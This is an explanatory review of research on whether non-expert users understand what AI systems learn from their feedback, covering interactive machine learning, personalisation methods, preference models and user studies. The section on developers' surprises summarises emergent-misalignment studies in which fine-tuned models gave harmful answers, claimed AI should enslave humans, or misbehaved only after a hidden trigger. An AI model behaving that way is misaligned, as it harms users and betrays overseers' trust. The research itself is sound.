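# Do non-expert users understand what an AI system learned from their feedback?

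## How a person's feedback changes a system

People who use AI systems also help to train them. When someone drags a message out of the spam folder, gives a film two stars or tells a chatbot to keep it shorter, the software may behave differently afterwards. Most of these people have never studied machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Since the early 2000s researchers have asked whether such people can train a system well, which is a separate question from whether they can tell what the system learned from them.

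A non-expert, or end user, is someone who uses or trains a system but has not studied machine learning. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, assume that this user does not understand the techniques deeply but may have a professional's knowledge of the data. Their examples include people who audit insurance claims or review medical evidence.

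Feedback is anything a user does that changes the system's later behaviour: labels, ratings, choices, edits, corrections, demonstrations, and ordinary use. For example, skipping a song is feedback if the music service then plays fewer songs like it.

Generalization is how a system applies what it learned from some cases to new ones. For example, after a user deletes three newsletters from one shop, the spam filter has to classify the fourth. It also has to classify the first newsletter from a different shop, which the user has given no feedback on.

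A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Someone who turns a thermostat up to thirty degrees to warm a room faster thinks it works like a tap, where turning it further increases the flow. Most thermostats only switch the heating on and off, so the room warms no faster and then gets too hot.

### Where the question came from

The phrase "interactive machine learning" predates today's chatbots by two decades. In *Interactive machine learning*, Ware and colleagues (2001) let people build classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) by hand on a simple two-dimensional display. Even users with no special knowledge of the subject often built good ones when a few attributes were enough to sort the items. Standard algorithms did better when many attributes interacted.

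Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University brought the term "interactive machine learning" into the study of human-computer interaction. In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), they proposed a loop in which the user trains a classifier, looks at its output and corrects it. Their tool, Crayons, helps interface designers pick out objects in camera images. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003) describes how it works. To pick out a hand, the user paints a few strokes of "skin" on it and a few of "background" on the wall. Crayons computes about 175 measurements for each pixel, builds a classifier from the painted pixels, ideally within one to three seconds, and tints the whole picture to show the result. The user then paints over the mistakes, and the cycle repeats.

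One sequence of pictures in that paper shows how the classifier generalized from each stroke to parts of the image the user had not touched. After the first strokes, it labelled too much of the image as background, including the hand. The user painted more skin, and the classifier then labelled most of the hand correctly. But it also labelled some of the wall as skin, which needed another correction.

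Five briefly trained people tried Crayons on four problems, and all reached 98% agreement with a careful hand-labelling in under ten minutes. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for finding a laser spot to five minutes and twenty seconds for finding skin. People who painted a little and then checked the result finished sooner than those who painted at length, and people who tried to predict what the classifier would do were slower than those who let it run. Fails and Olsen acknowledge that five people are too few for statistics. A more important limit is that users could pass the test by fixing whatever looked wrong, without knowing which of the 175 measurements the classifier relied on. Fails and Olsen said they wanted the classifier to reflect the designer's intent "as expressed in concrete examples", and gave up on predicting that intent in new situations. That is reasonable when every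 error shows up as a patch of colour on the screen, but much less so when the classifier will sort next month's emails, where the user can't yet see the errors.

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) defines interactive machine learning by contrasting it with the usual process, in which specialists collect data, choose features (the properties of the input that a model can use), train a model and consult its future users at occasional meetings. In the interactive version, the model changes immediately in response to the user's input, and each change is small and affects only one aspect of the model. The user sees the result and responds. For example, a person likes a film, the list of recommendations changes, and the person likes or dislikes something on the new list.

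They argued that user and system shape each other so closely in this loop that neither can be studied alone. An algorithm that does well with idealised input may do badly with people. Several research groups had let people train simulated agents by giving rewards, and found that people give more praise than blame. With a common class of algorithms, which add up reward over the long term, this led many agents to avoid the goal their trainers were teaching them to reach, because reaching it ends the episode and so ends the praise. In another experiment, users taught an agent to bake a cake. The rewards were supposed to judge what the agent had just done, but people rewarded objects they wanted it to pick up next, such as an empty bowl, and the algorithm treated these hints as feedback on past actions.

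A system can also influence what a person tries to teach it. Students who trained gesture-controlled musical instruments sometimes changed their goals to fit what the system could learn, and people who taught a robot that asked constant questions reported losing track of what they were teaching. When the intended lesson changes during training, it is hard to say afterwards whether the system learned it.

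Amershi and colleagues covered only people who knowingly set out to improve a system. They excluded, for example, websites that adapt to a visitor's clicks without the visitor's knowledge. This scope suited tools like Crayons, which people train deliberately. Today's assistants also learn from ordinary conversation, and their users may not know that they are teaching the system.

### One correction, four routes

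Suppose a user reads a long reply from an assistant and types "keep it shorter", and the next reply is short. The system doesn't have to learn anything to do this, because the instruction is still part of the conversation that the model processes. What remains of the instruction next week depends on how the developer built the system. There are four main possibilities, and the short reply looks the same to the user in all of them.

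One way to change a system with a person's feedback is to train a small personal addition to its model. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Retraining them all for each user would cost too much, so developers freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a server trains one adapter on many people's data to teach the model the task, and the phone then trains a second on its owner's history.

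Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models nightly on feedback from simulated users. A separate program reads the user's reaction to each attempt and classifies it as approval, rejection or unclear. "Keep it shorter" would probably count as a rejection, specifically the kind in which one part of the answer missed the request. In the shopping tasks, a rejection triggers a second attempt with a hint. If the user seems content with the second attempt, the system saves it as a training example, along with a record that it was better than the first. The adapter trains overnight, and the assistant is different in the morning. The effect of an example does not last forever, because each night's training replays only the 150 most recent ones.

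The user sees this only through later replies, because an adapter is a file of numbers. The user also can't see when the system has misread their feedback. In one of Kongsilp's tests, the simulated customers could not check whether the agent had done what they asked, and 80% of the lessons turned out to be failures they had thanked it for. A real customer who says thank you to be polite would not suspect that the thanks was a training signal.

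Even the timing can be obscure. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, avoid retraining for each user: a second network, trained in advance on other people's data, converts a batch of new interactions directly into an adapter. To save computation, the system can wait until the evidence of a mismatch is large enough. It keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + u_t)$$

where $u_t$ measures how much worse the personalised model predicts the user's latest exchanges than the unpersonalised one does. Only when $S_t$ reaches a threshold does the adapter change. A single request for brevity might therefore have no lasting effect for some time, and then take effect together with everything else that had piled up. From the user's chair, the waiting period looks exactly like being ignored.

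A different approach leaves the language model unchanged and updates an estimate of what the user likes. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, represent a person as a short list of numbers, each setting how much one quality of a reply matters to that person. They estimate the list from 10 to 20 choices between pairs of replies, then steer the model towards replies that score well. In their tests, real users preferred the steered replies to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. With this method, a user has to express "keep it shorter" by choosing a short reply over a long one, and the estimate can change immediately. But the short reply may also have been plainer or had fewer caveats, and the choice alone does not show which quality the user wanted.

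The user would learn little from the numbers, because the qualities inferred from the data have no names. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, attach plain-language descriptions to what a preference model (a model that predicts which of two options a person will choose) has inferred, so that the person can read and edit them. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on choosing films, participants' edits made the predictions more accurate. So at least some of what the model had inferred was wrong or incomplete, and people could improve it once they could read it.

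The third possibility is that the assistant stores a note, such as "prefers short replies", which the software adds to the model's input in later conversations. The model's weights don't change. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024, the assistant wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, typically the word "remember". A request to "keep it shorter" without such a cue could easily have gone unsaved. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), a background process has also composed memories from many past chats since April 2025, and a stronger version was released to users in June 2026. The system can now save a preference without being asked, while the user is doing something else.

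Notes are the easiest of the four to inspect. A ChatGPT user may be able to open a summary of what the assistant remembers, correct it, and look under a reply for the sources that shaped it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary can omit details and that the listed sources may not cover every factor. Xie and colleagues count stored text as a burden because the model has to process it again with each request. For users, though, it has the advantage of being the only form of storage they can read directly.

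Finally, when the user clicks thumbs-down on the long reply, the developer can later use that rating, along with many others, to train a new version of the model. Users can opt out of having their conversations train ChatGPT, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if they give a reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. Anthropic likewise stores the whole related conversation when a user rates a reply from its assistant, Claude.

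On this route, feedback changes the model that everyone uses, and only when the next version comes out. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding assistant whose developer gathers billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from user interactions, converts them into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights and produces a new version every five hours. Even with such frequent updates, individual users can't see what their own feedback changed. If a user clicks to show a preference for shorter replies and the next version writes them, the cause may be that click, thousands of other people's clicks, or something unrelated. If most other users preferred long replies, the next version may write longer ones.

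### Three things a user might understand

A person in this position could understand three things. The first is how the system learns in general, for example that ratings are pooled while a memory is saved as a note. The second is what the system learned from this particular feedback, which might be "short replies", "short replies to emails", or "no introductions". The third is how the system will act on new cases, such as whether next week's summary of a contract will leave out a clause to save space. A tutorial teaches the first. The question of whether people understand what a system learned from their own feedback is about the second and third.

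In practice, a user can have one of these without the other. Crayons users could see how the classifier treated every pixel in front of them, but they could not have stated its rule. A user with a note that reads "prefers short replies" has the rule in plain English and still cannot be sure what will happen to the contract. Dudley and Kristensson give two reasons why such gaps are hard to close. A user may choose an example because of something the system cannot represent, and the model may then change in ways the user finds neither intuitive nor predictable.

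People can also notice that a system adapts and be wrong about why. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) suggests that people who use chatbots as companions may be right that the chatbot adjusts to them but misunderstand how, and that many mistake the adjustment for real care.

General knowledge also does not guarantee good judgement of particular outputs. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant whose suggestions included planted spelling and grammar mistakes. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched one that also explained how it works. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. However, an eight-person pilot had pointed the opposite way. In the pilot, 11% of the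 suggestions accepted by the better-informed writers contained mistakes, compared with 22% for the rest. The experiment also concerned oversight of suggestions, not what an assistant had learned from its user. Still, it is a reason not to assume that explaining machine learning to people will help them spot a system's mistakes.

Rismani and colleagues suspect that the explanation made people trust the assistant too much. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is. A driver who follows the satnav through familiar streets but checks the road signs near a new bypass is well calibrated. Feedback makes calibration harder because it changes the system's reliability unevenly. For example, a user tells an assistant that she is vegetarian, sees the steak recipes disappear, and stops checking the ingredients. She is then relying on it too much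 if it still suggests recipes that contain gelatine.

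## Why the same feedback supports different lessons

A user tells an assistant "I'm vegetarian", and it stops suggesting steak but still suggests gelatine. The feedback was correct, but it fits both "no meat dishes" and "nothing made from slaughtered animals". An assistant that learned either lesson would behave the same way until a recipe for jelly came up. When the same feedback fits several lessons equally well, the lesson is underdetermined. This means a user can give perfect feedback and understand machine learning, yet still leave the system with the wrong lesson.

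### A worked example

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, shows the problem in a few lines of arithmetic. Developers of language models now use it to turn people's choices between replies into a preference model. It describes each reply by a list of features and gives each feature a weight. The probability that a person picks reply A over reply B is

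$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the features of the two replies and $w$ is the list of weights. The model subtracts B's features from A's, multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic function $\sigma$ then converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.50, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

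Suppose replies have only two features, shortness and formality. In every pair the user sees, one reply is one unit shorter and one unit more formal than the other, so the difference is (1, 1). She always picks the shorter, more formal reply. The table shows three sets of weights a model could learn from her choices, and what each predicts.

| Weights (shortness, formality) | What the user seems to want | Short and formal over long and informal (the pairs she saw) | Short and informal over long and formal (a new pair) |
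|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | short replies | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | formal replies | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | both equally | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All three sets of weights fit her choices equally well but give different predictions for the new pair. A thousand more choices of the same kind would not distinguish them, because the prediction for each choice depends only on the sum of the two weights. Even (3, −1) fits, though it implies that she dislikes formality.

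The training software still has to produce one set of weights. Because she always chooses the same way, larger weights always fit her choices slightly better, so without a constraint they would grow indefinitely. Developers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights, most often the sum of their squares. That sum is 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but only 2 for (1, 1), so the software picks the even split. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, a paper on predicting breeding values from genetic markers, gives the general rule that with $k$ identical predictors, this penalty gives each one $1/k$ of the weight it would get alone.

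If the user cared only about length, the model predicts her past choices as well as the correct one would. But it rates a short informal reply and a long formal one equally, though she would have picked the short one.

The model may learn a different lesson if the software uses a different penalty. If the software penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, all three rows of the table receive the same penalty. When features almost coincide, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and discard the rest, as *Modelling of the breadth of expression from promoter architectures* explains for a genetics problem. The model might then be entirely right or entirely wrong about this user, depending on small irregularities in her data. The developer chose the penalty before the user gave any feedback, and she cannot see it.

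One choice between a short informal reply and a long formal one would largely settle whether the user was responding to length or formality, but users rarely decide which pairs they see. A stated reason would also help. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a person who says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape also implies that its weight doesn't matter.

Real models have far more than two features. Wojtowicz and colleagues represented each option with 4,096 numbers and collected 20 choices from each person. Twenty choices can fix the weights in at most 20 directions, which leaves at least 4,076 in which the weights can change without affecting the fit. They therefore restricted the model to ten properties that a language model had generated as plausible reasons for choosing, such as a film's emotional depth. Using these properties instead of ten random directions improved predictions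 of unseen choices by 8.1 percentage points on moral dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Since the choices were the same in both cases, the improvement came from background knowledge about which differences people tend to care about.

### Why people rarely notice the problem

People already have this background knowledge. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown has smaller classes and comes earlier in the alphabet. Nobody thinks the alphabet was the reason, but a Bradley-Terry model that includes both features would initially treat them as equally plausible reasons.

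Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) describe a broader difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. Designers often want to know about a mental state, such as a preference, but their data record only behaviour, so they have to infer what people wanted from what they did. The paper's fictional example is a smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he keeps only a few small bags at home. The pantry is meant to learn his preferences, but it learns only what he will eat, so when the Doritos keep disappearing, it orders bigger bags.

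They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander can't interpret the time an echo takes to return without knowing how sound travels through water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, inferring preferences from behaviour requires some psychology. More data on the owner's snacking would help the pantry predict his snacking, but would not reveal how much he wishes he snacked.

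The pantry has a harder task than the model in the worked example. The user in that example picked what she really preferred, and only her reason was unclear, whereas the pantry's owner does things he would rather not do. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this happens on a large scale, and cite an audit of Facebook. The Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users in the United States, and the reverse held for Black users. The pattern remained after the auditors controlled for users' interest in the content. When the auditors asked them directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally.

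Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to people scrolling automatically, which lets in biases they would reject on reflection. Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment. This evidence is indirect but consistent with their explanation. If they are right, the Feed learned something accurate about its users' behaviour that few of them meant to teach it.

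People start inferring each other's preferences from their choices early in life. According to the studies that *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reviews, children recognise by about 18 months that other people can like different things from them. Preschoolers also take account of what was available. For example, if someone takes only blue toys from a box of mostly red ones, that is better evidence that they like blue than if they take the same toys from a box of blue ones. Adults also do this well. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Their rankings agreed with a model that reasons backwards from a choice to the preferences likely to have produced it.

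*The Child as Econometrician* explains children's inferences with a choice model from economics. Much like Bradley-Terry, the model assumes that people pick the option they value most. People and preference models may therefore use similar arithmetic. A more likely difference is that people start with a short list of sensible reasons for a choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people do this so effortlessly that they don't notice. Someone used to listeners who make these inferences has little reason to spell out that her feedback is about length and not tone.

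Language models have much of the same knowledge as people, and Wojtowicz and colleagues found that a model can reliably give sensible reasons for a choice when asked to explain it in words. But when a developer trains the model on that choice, nothing restricts the changes in its weights to those reasons. An assistant that writes notes may therefore have an advantage over one that learns from clicks, because it has to put what it learned into words.

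### What preference data reward

How much this matters in practice depends on how often features coincide in real feedback. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven datasets in which people had chosen between replies. For each dataset, they trained a small network to break down the difference between two replies into a few recurring features from a list of 32. A language model then described each feature in words. They also estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, with length held constant. Predicting people's choices from about four features per pair achieved 67% of the improvement over guessing that a preference model trained directly on the text did.

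On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' replies, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering the chance by 31 points. Many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but voters preferred the reply that complied. A preference model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the other abilities they tested.

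In that case the model learned what the voters had rewarded. Another dataset, Community Alignment, is closer to the worked example. In that dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain this. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the replies had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. The raters were probably voting against irrelevance. But their votes also fit the lesson "avoid sustainability", and a model that learned this could apply it to a question about home insulation, where sustainability is relevant.

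Similarly, in HH-RLHF, an older dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. Perhaps the raters wanted an answer where one was possible, but a model could also satisfy their ratings by sounding certain about everything.

These figures are correlations, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which features caused people's choices. The data doesn't identify the causes for a model trained on it either, so the model can learn a feature even if no one cared about it. The raters' explanations only partly resolve this. In a sample of 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment, 60% matched at least one of the features present in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random. Some of the rest were too brief or vague to match anything, and people are not very good at explaining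 their choices.

Feedback can also only show preferences about differences that appear in the replies people compare. If both replies in every pair take a secular view, no number of ratings will show whether the rater would have preferred a religious one. Community Alignment and a dataset called PRISM both asked people to start conversations that touched on their values. PRISM took its replies from 21 different models, and the replies differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment had one model write four replies with deliberately different values, so they differed in content.

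### Developers are surprised too

Underdetermination is also a problem for developers, who know how training works, choose the training examples, and can read all of them. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers still teach models things they did not intend.

Murray and colleagues' main case is Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. About 11,000 of the training examples taught the model to push back against users. In about 250 of these, the user asked when someone had invented something he hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct answer denied that he had. The finished model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which is true. All 250 examples fit "deny false claims about inventions", but they fit "deny any claim about an invention phrased like this" just as well.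 The researchers confirmed the cause by training new versions of the model. False denials became rarer when they either removed some of these examples or added questions about true inventions.

Tülu 3 also tends to write unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single set of programming exercises. Commercial models have similar quirks. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues couldn't trace the cause because Haiku's training data are not public.

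The biggest surprises come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security holes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and in a later paper used the term "weird generalization" for the wider phenomenon, in which narrow behaviour in the training examples spreads into much broader behaviour. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a particular trigger, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

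Later work has reproduced the effect many times. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow data about medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers to prompts from other fields 27% to 35% of the time.

Some results make it doubtful that the model became misaligned only because it learned from the insecure code that it was supposed to be malicious. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real people's answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned, which is comparable to some published rates for insecure code. So part of the effect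 may come from narrow fine-tuning in general, whatever the examples contain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested, since some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model, while others attribute the effect to the intent that the examples imply or to the training process itself.

What a model picks up from examples also depends on how they are presented. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed eight examples of harmful advice in a model's prompt, without any fine-tuning. About a third of the model's scored replies to other questions were misaligned when the examples appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with about 1% when the same text appeared as documents.

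What a model learns also depends on its earlier training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares ten copies of a small language model that differ only in the random numbers used in their original training. All ten received the same fine-tuning on facts about invented people, cities and countries. The copies then scored between 30% and 54% on new questions that required combining two of those facts. Someone who knew every training example and the exact procedure would still not have known which score to expect.

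Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested how well such effects can be predicted. They trained models to show one trait at a time, from a list of 24, and measured how the others changed. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects from a description of the experiment, and its forecasts had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the results. Using the results of the same fine-tuning on other models as the forecast worked much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

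Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that a model's behaviour in the field it was trained on can help predict its behaviour in other fields. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one field and counted how often the advice was unsafe in another. The two rates followed roughly the same line across models:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

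Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the shares of unsafe answers in the two fields, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is a standard transformation that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. The slope $\beta$ describes how strongly the behaviour spreads. In the model Mukherjee and colleagues tested for this, changing the strength of weight decay, a relative of the squared penalty in the worked example, moved the slope by at most 0.13. Training only the last few layers lowered it more. The line also gave useful predictions for models left out of the fit, although the predictions were much less accurate for unsafe advice than for flattery. Fitting the line requires fine-tuning several models and testing them in both fields.

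## How non-experts picture the systems they train

A developer can investigate what a model learned by training several versions and comparing them, but a user usually has only a mental model based on what the system has done so far, what they have heard about computers, and how they would teach another person. In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2020) told volunteers not to worry about how a learning system worked while teaching it, but the volunteers developed theories about it anyway.

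Non-experts misunderstand the systems they train in four main ways. They assume that the system knows why they corrected it and that it reasons as a person would. They are wrong about which inputs it uses, and they expect a single correction to have a large effect straight away. One person can easily make several of these mistakes with the same device.

### Assuming the system knows the reason

The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes its owners made, and then kept adjusting it. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households about living with one. In ten of the households, someone also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed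 on the thermostat and what they thought of it.

One man said in February 2012 that his Nest thermostat seemed to understand what temperature he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of removing it. "I feel like I've lost control over it", he told the interviewers. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down, and the Nest added the change to its schedule as if it were a new habit.

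The Nest thermostat had recorded a temperature and a time. It could not detect the daughter's presence, so the same turn of the dial could have meant "cooler while she is here" or "cooler from now on". Her father knew which one he meant, and it is easy to forget that a device lacks information that seems so obvious.

Other owners had expected the Nest to work out a sensible average, or a schedule that saved energy, and were disappointed when it seemed only to memorise what they did. One had adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun. The resulting schedule was "all over the map", so he erased it and limited himself to three changes a day. Another set his schedule by hand so that the Nest would not learn from his family, who in his view often set the temperature too high or too low. Both men had realised that the Nest could not distinguish a whim from a preference,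 so they controlled the adjustments it learned from.

These Nest owners had an advantage over most people who train a system, because they could read the learned schedule on their phones. But the schedule didn't show which of their actions had produced an entry, or whether the Nest was still learning. One diarist wrote that he couldn't tell whether it had finished learning.

For people with regular habits, the mistaken assumption did little harm. Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept a steady routine or a constant temperature. Eight said it learned badly. Owners who adjusted the temperature to suit changing circumstances tended to have more trouble. Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark a change as an exception, but doubted that people would always recognize an exception when they made it.

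Nearly all the main users in the study were men, and most were well off and good with technology. The sample is therefore unrepresentative, but unfamiliarity with technology is also a poor explanation for their confusion.

### Assuming it reasons as a person would

In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to train an image recogniser on their phones. Each participant chose three similar objects at home, such as spice jars, which people can easily tell apart themselves, and took 30 photos of each. The researchers asked for a recogniser that would work anywhere, at any time, for anyone. About half of the participants had never heard of machine learning or didn't know what it did.

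Almost all participants photographed the label, which was sensible because the label is often what distinguishes two jars. But many of the participants who mentioned labels thought the recogniser would read them. One described it as recognising cereals by name. The recogniser was a neural network that matched visual patterns. It could pick up the colour and shape of the lettering, but it had no step that turned letters into words. Four participants also photographed the contents, such as cinnamon powder. Although a person knows that the jar and the powder are the same product, the network received two sets of pictures that looked nothing alike but were tagged as the same product.

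Thinking about human vision also helped people teach. In their first attempt, 77 participants varied their photos, most often by changing the distance or viewpoint, and many explained that the recogniser needed to see different angles or backgrounds. People can recognise a jar from the side or in dim light, and these participants reasoned that the network would need practice to do the same. The other 23 took photos with no variation. Five of them said that consistency was important, and one described his method as "Keeping the pictures the same." Consistency does help when it means that training photos resemble the ones the recogniser will be given later. These participants took it to mean near-identical photos, from which the network can learn very little about how else the object might look.

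Children make similar mistakes. Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, watched 14 children aged 7 to 13 train Google's Teachable Machine, a web page that sorts webcam images into categories. The children used origami shapes, and three of them waved the paper while recording. Caleb, 11, said the classifier "did better with motion". But it looked at one still image at a time, so it could not detect movement. The waving may still have helped, since it showed the shapes in more positions. All three children's classifiers worked when the children tested them, but had problems when the children demonstrated them to the group.

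Adults often explain things by giving rules. In one of the two studies by Ramos and colleagues, 20 people taught a system to label documents as about business, food or both. Some told it to look at the title first, or to choose "food" if certain words appeared more than five times. Although they knew a document could have both labels, many thought of each piece of knowledge as belonging to only one label, and some rejected "money" as too general to be useful. In the other study, people taught a system to find things in pictures. One described a person riding a bicycle by saying that there is a person and there is a bicycle. That also describes someone standing next to a bicycle, but a human listener would infer that the person was riding it.

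None of the volunteers explicitly distinguished the learner, which adjusts a model's parameters, from the model, which makes the predictions. Someone who pictures a single machine may expect it to obey a rule that the learner may only weigh against other evidence. However, researchers played the part of the system in these studies, saying when they "understood" something or didn't. The volunteers were therefore talking to people, which probably encouraged them to explain things as they would to people.

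The same assumption appears among people who build models for their own work. In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Qian Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) interviewed 14 such people and 10 of the consultants who help them, and surveyed another 98. A botanist who wanted a system to detect whether plants were healthy planned to give it videos, because biologists already judge plants by looking at them. But information that is enough for a biologist may not be enough for a model without that training. The consultants said the hardest part of the job was turning a real-world problem into one a model could learn, which sometimes took them up to two months.

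Language models have made this kind of teaching much more common, because anyone can now write a prompt, the text that tells a model what to do. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, found that people without AI expertise struggled to design prompts for a chatbot, partly because they treated it as a person. According to Chuniversiteit, a website that summarises software research, some techniques already known to help were giving examples of the conversation you want, laying the prompt out a little like program code, and repeating yourself. Few people would instruct a colleague that way, so someone who pictures the chatbot as a colleague is less likely to try these techniques.

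### Being wrong about the inputs

People also have to guess what information a system receives. In the earliest field study of this question, *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) installed screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. The colour of each screen, from red to green, showed how willing the manager was likely to be to accept an interruption. The software had learned this over three months by asking the managers once an hour how interruptible they were and recording activity on their computers and sound in their offices. Its estimates agreed with the managers' own answers at least 93% of the time.

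Eight people who worked for these managers used the screens for six weeks. None of them knew anything about programming or machine learning. Tullio and colleagues interviewed them once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, asking each time what the system sensed and how it turned this into a colour.

The participants often named the manager's calendar, which the system did not use, although for one manager it did detect whether a calendar window was open on the screen. They also correctly named talking and keyboard activity. Some of their reasons for ruling out an input had little to do with evidence. One person decided there could be no camera because it would be "too Big Brother", and happened to be right. Before the study, they had judged availability mainly by whether the manager's door was open, but the system could not sense the door. It also could not detect whether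 the manager was in the room, so it sometimes showed an empty office as available.

The thermostat owners and office workers did not notice that inputs were missing, whereas people training a system with a camera more often overlook something that is in the picture. Kevin, a 13-year-old in the study by Dwivedi and colleagues, wore a blue coat while training a classifier to recognise a blue origami ghost, and the coat was determining the predictions. When an adult pointed this out, he saw the connection and bent down out of the frame to take new pictures. These showed more of the background, which caused a different error. He blamed that error on the light, which he said "has all the colors of the rainbow".

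Another boy, John, noticed that his classifier worked for his own face with a piece of origami but became unreliable when an adult tried it. He solved the problem by covering the camera completely with a coloured sticker. The classifier then worked well, but it was recognising colours instead of origami.

Children found many of these errors when they swapped classifiers with a partner. A classifier that had seen every shape next to one child's face would fail for another child, which showed that it had learned the face along with the shape. Adults can diagnose such errors without a partner. One participant in the study by Hong and colleagues suspected that the recogniser had confused her curry with her cumin because the black stove behind the curry looked like the cumin's black cap.

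The people Yang and colleagues interviewed knew what data they had put in, but many did not understand what a feature was. They thought of features as things they could point to, such as the columns of a spreadsheet or particular words in a text. This works for simple models but fails when a feature combines several pieces of information, as when a model of house sales uses the price per square metre and the spreadsheet has only price and area. "Feature is magic", one survey respondent wrote, adding that he could feel its impact without knowing what was happening. A software engineer who spent a week on features without any improvement concluded that they were useless.

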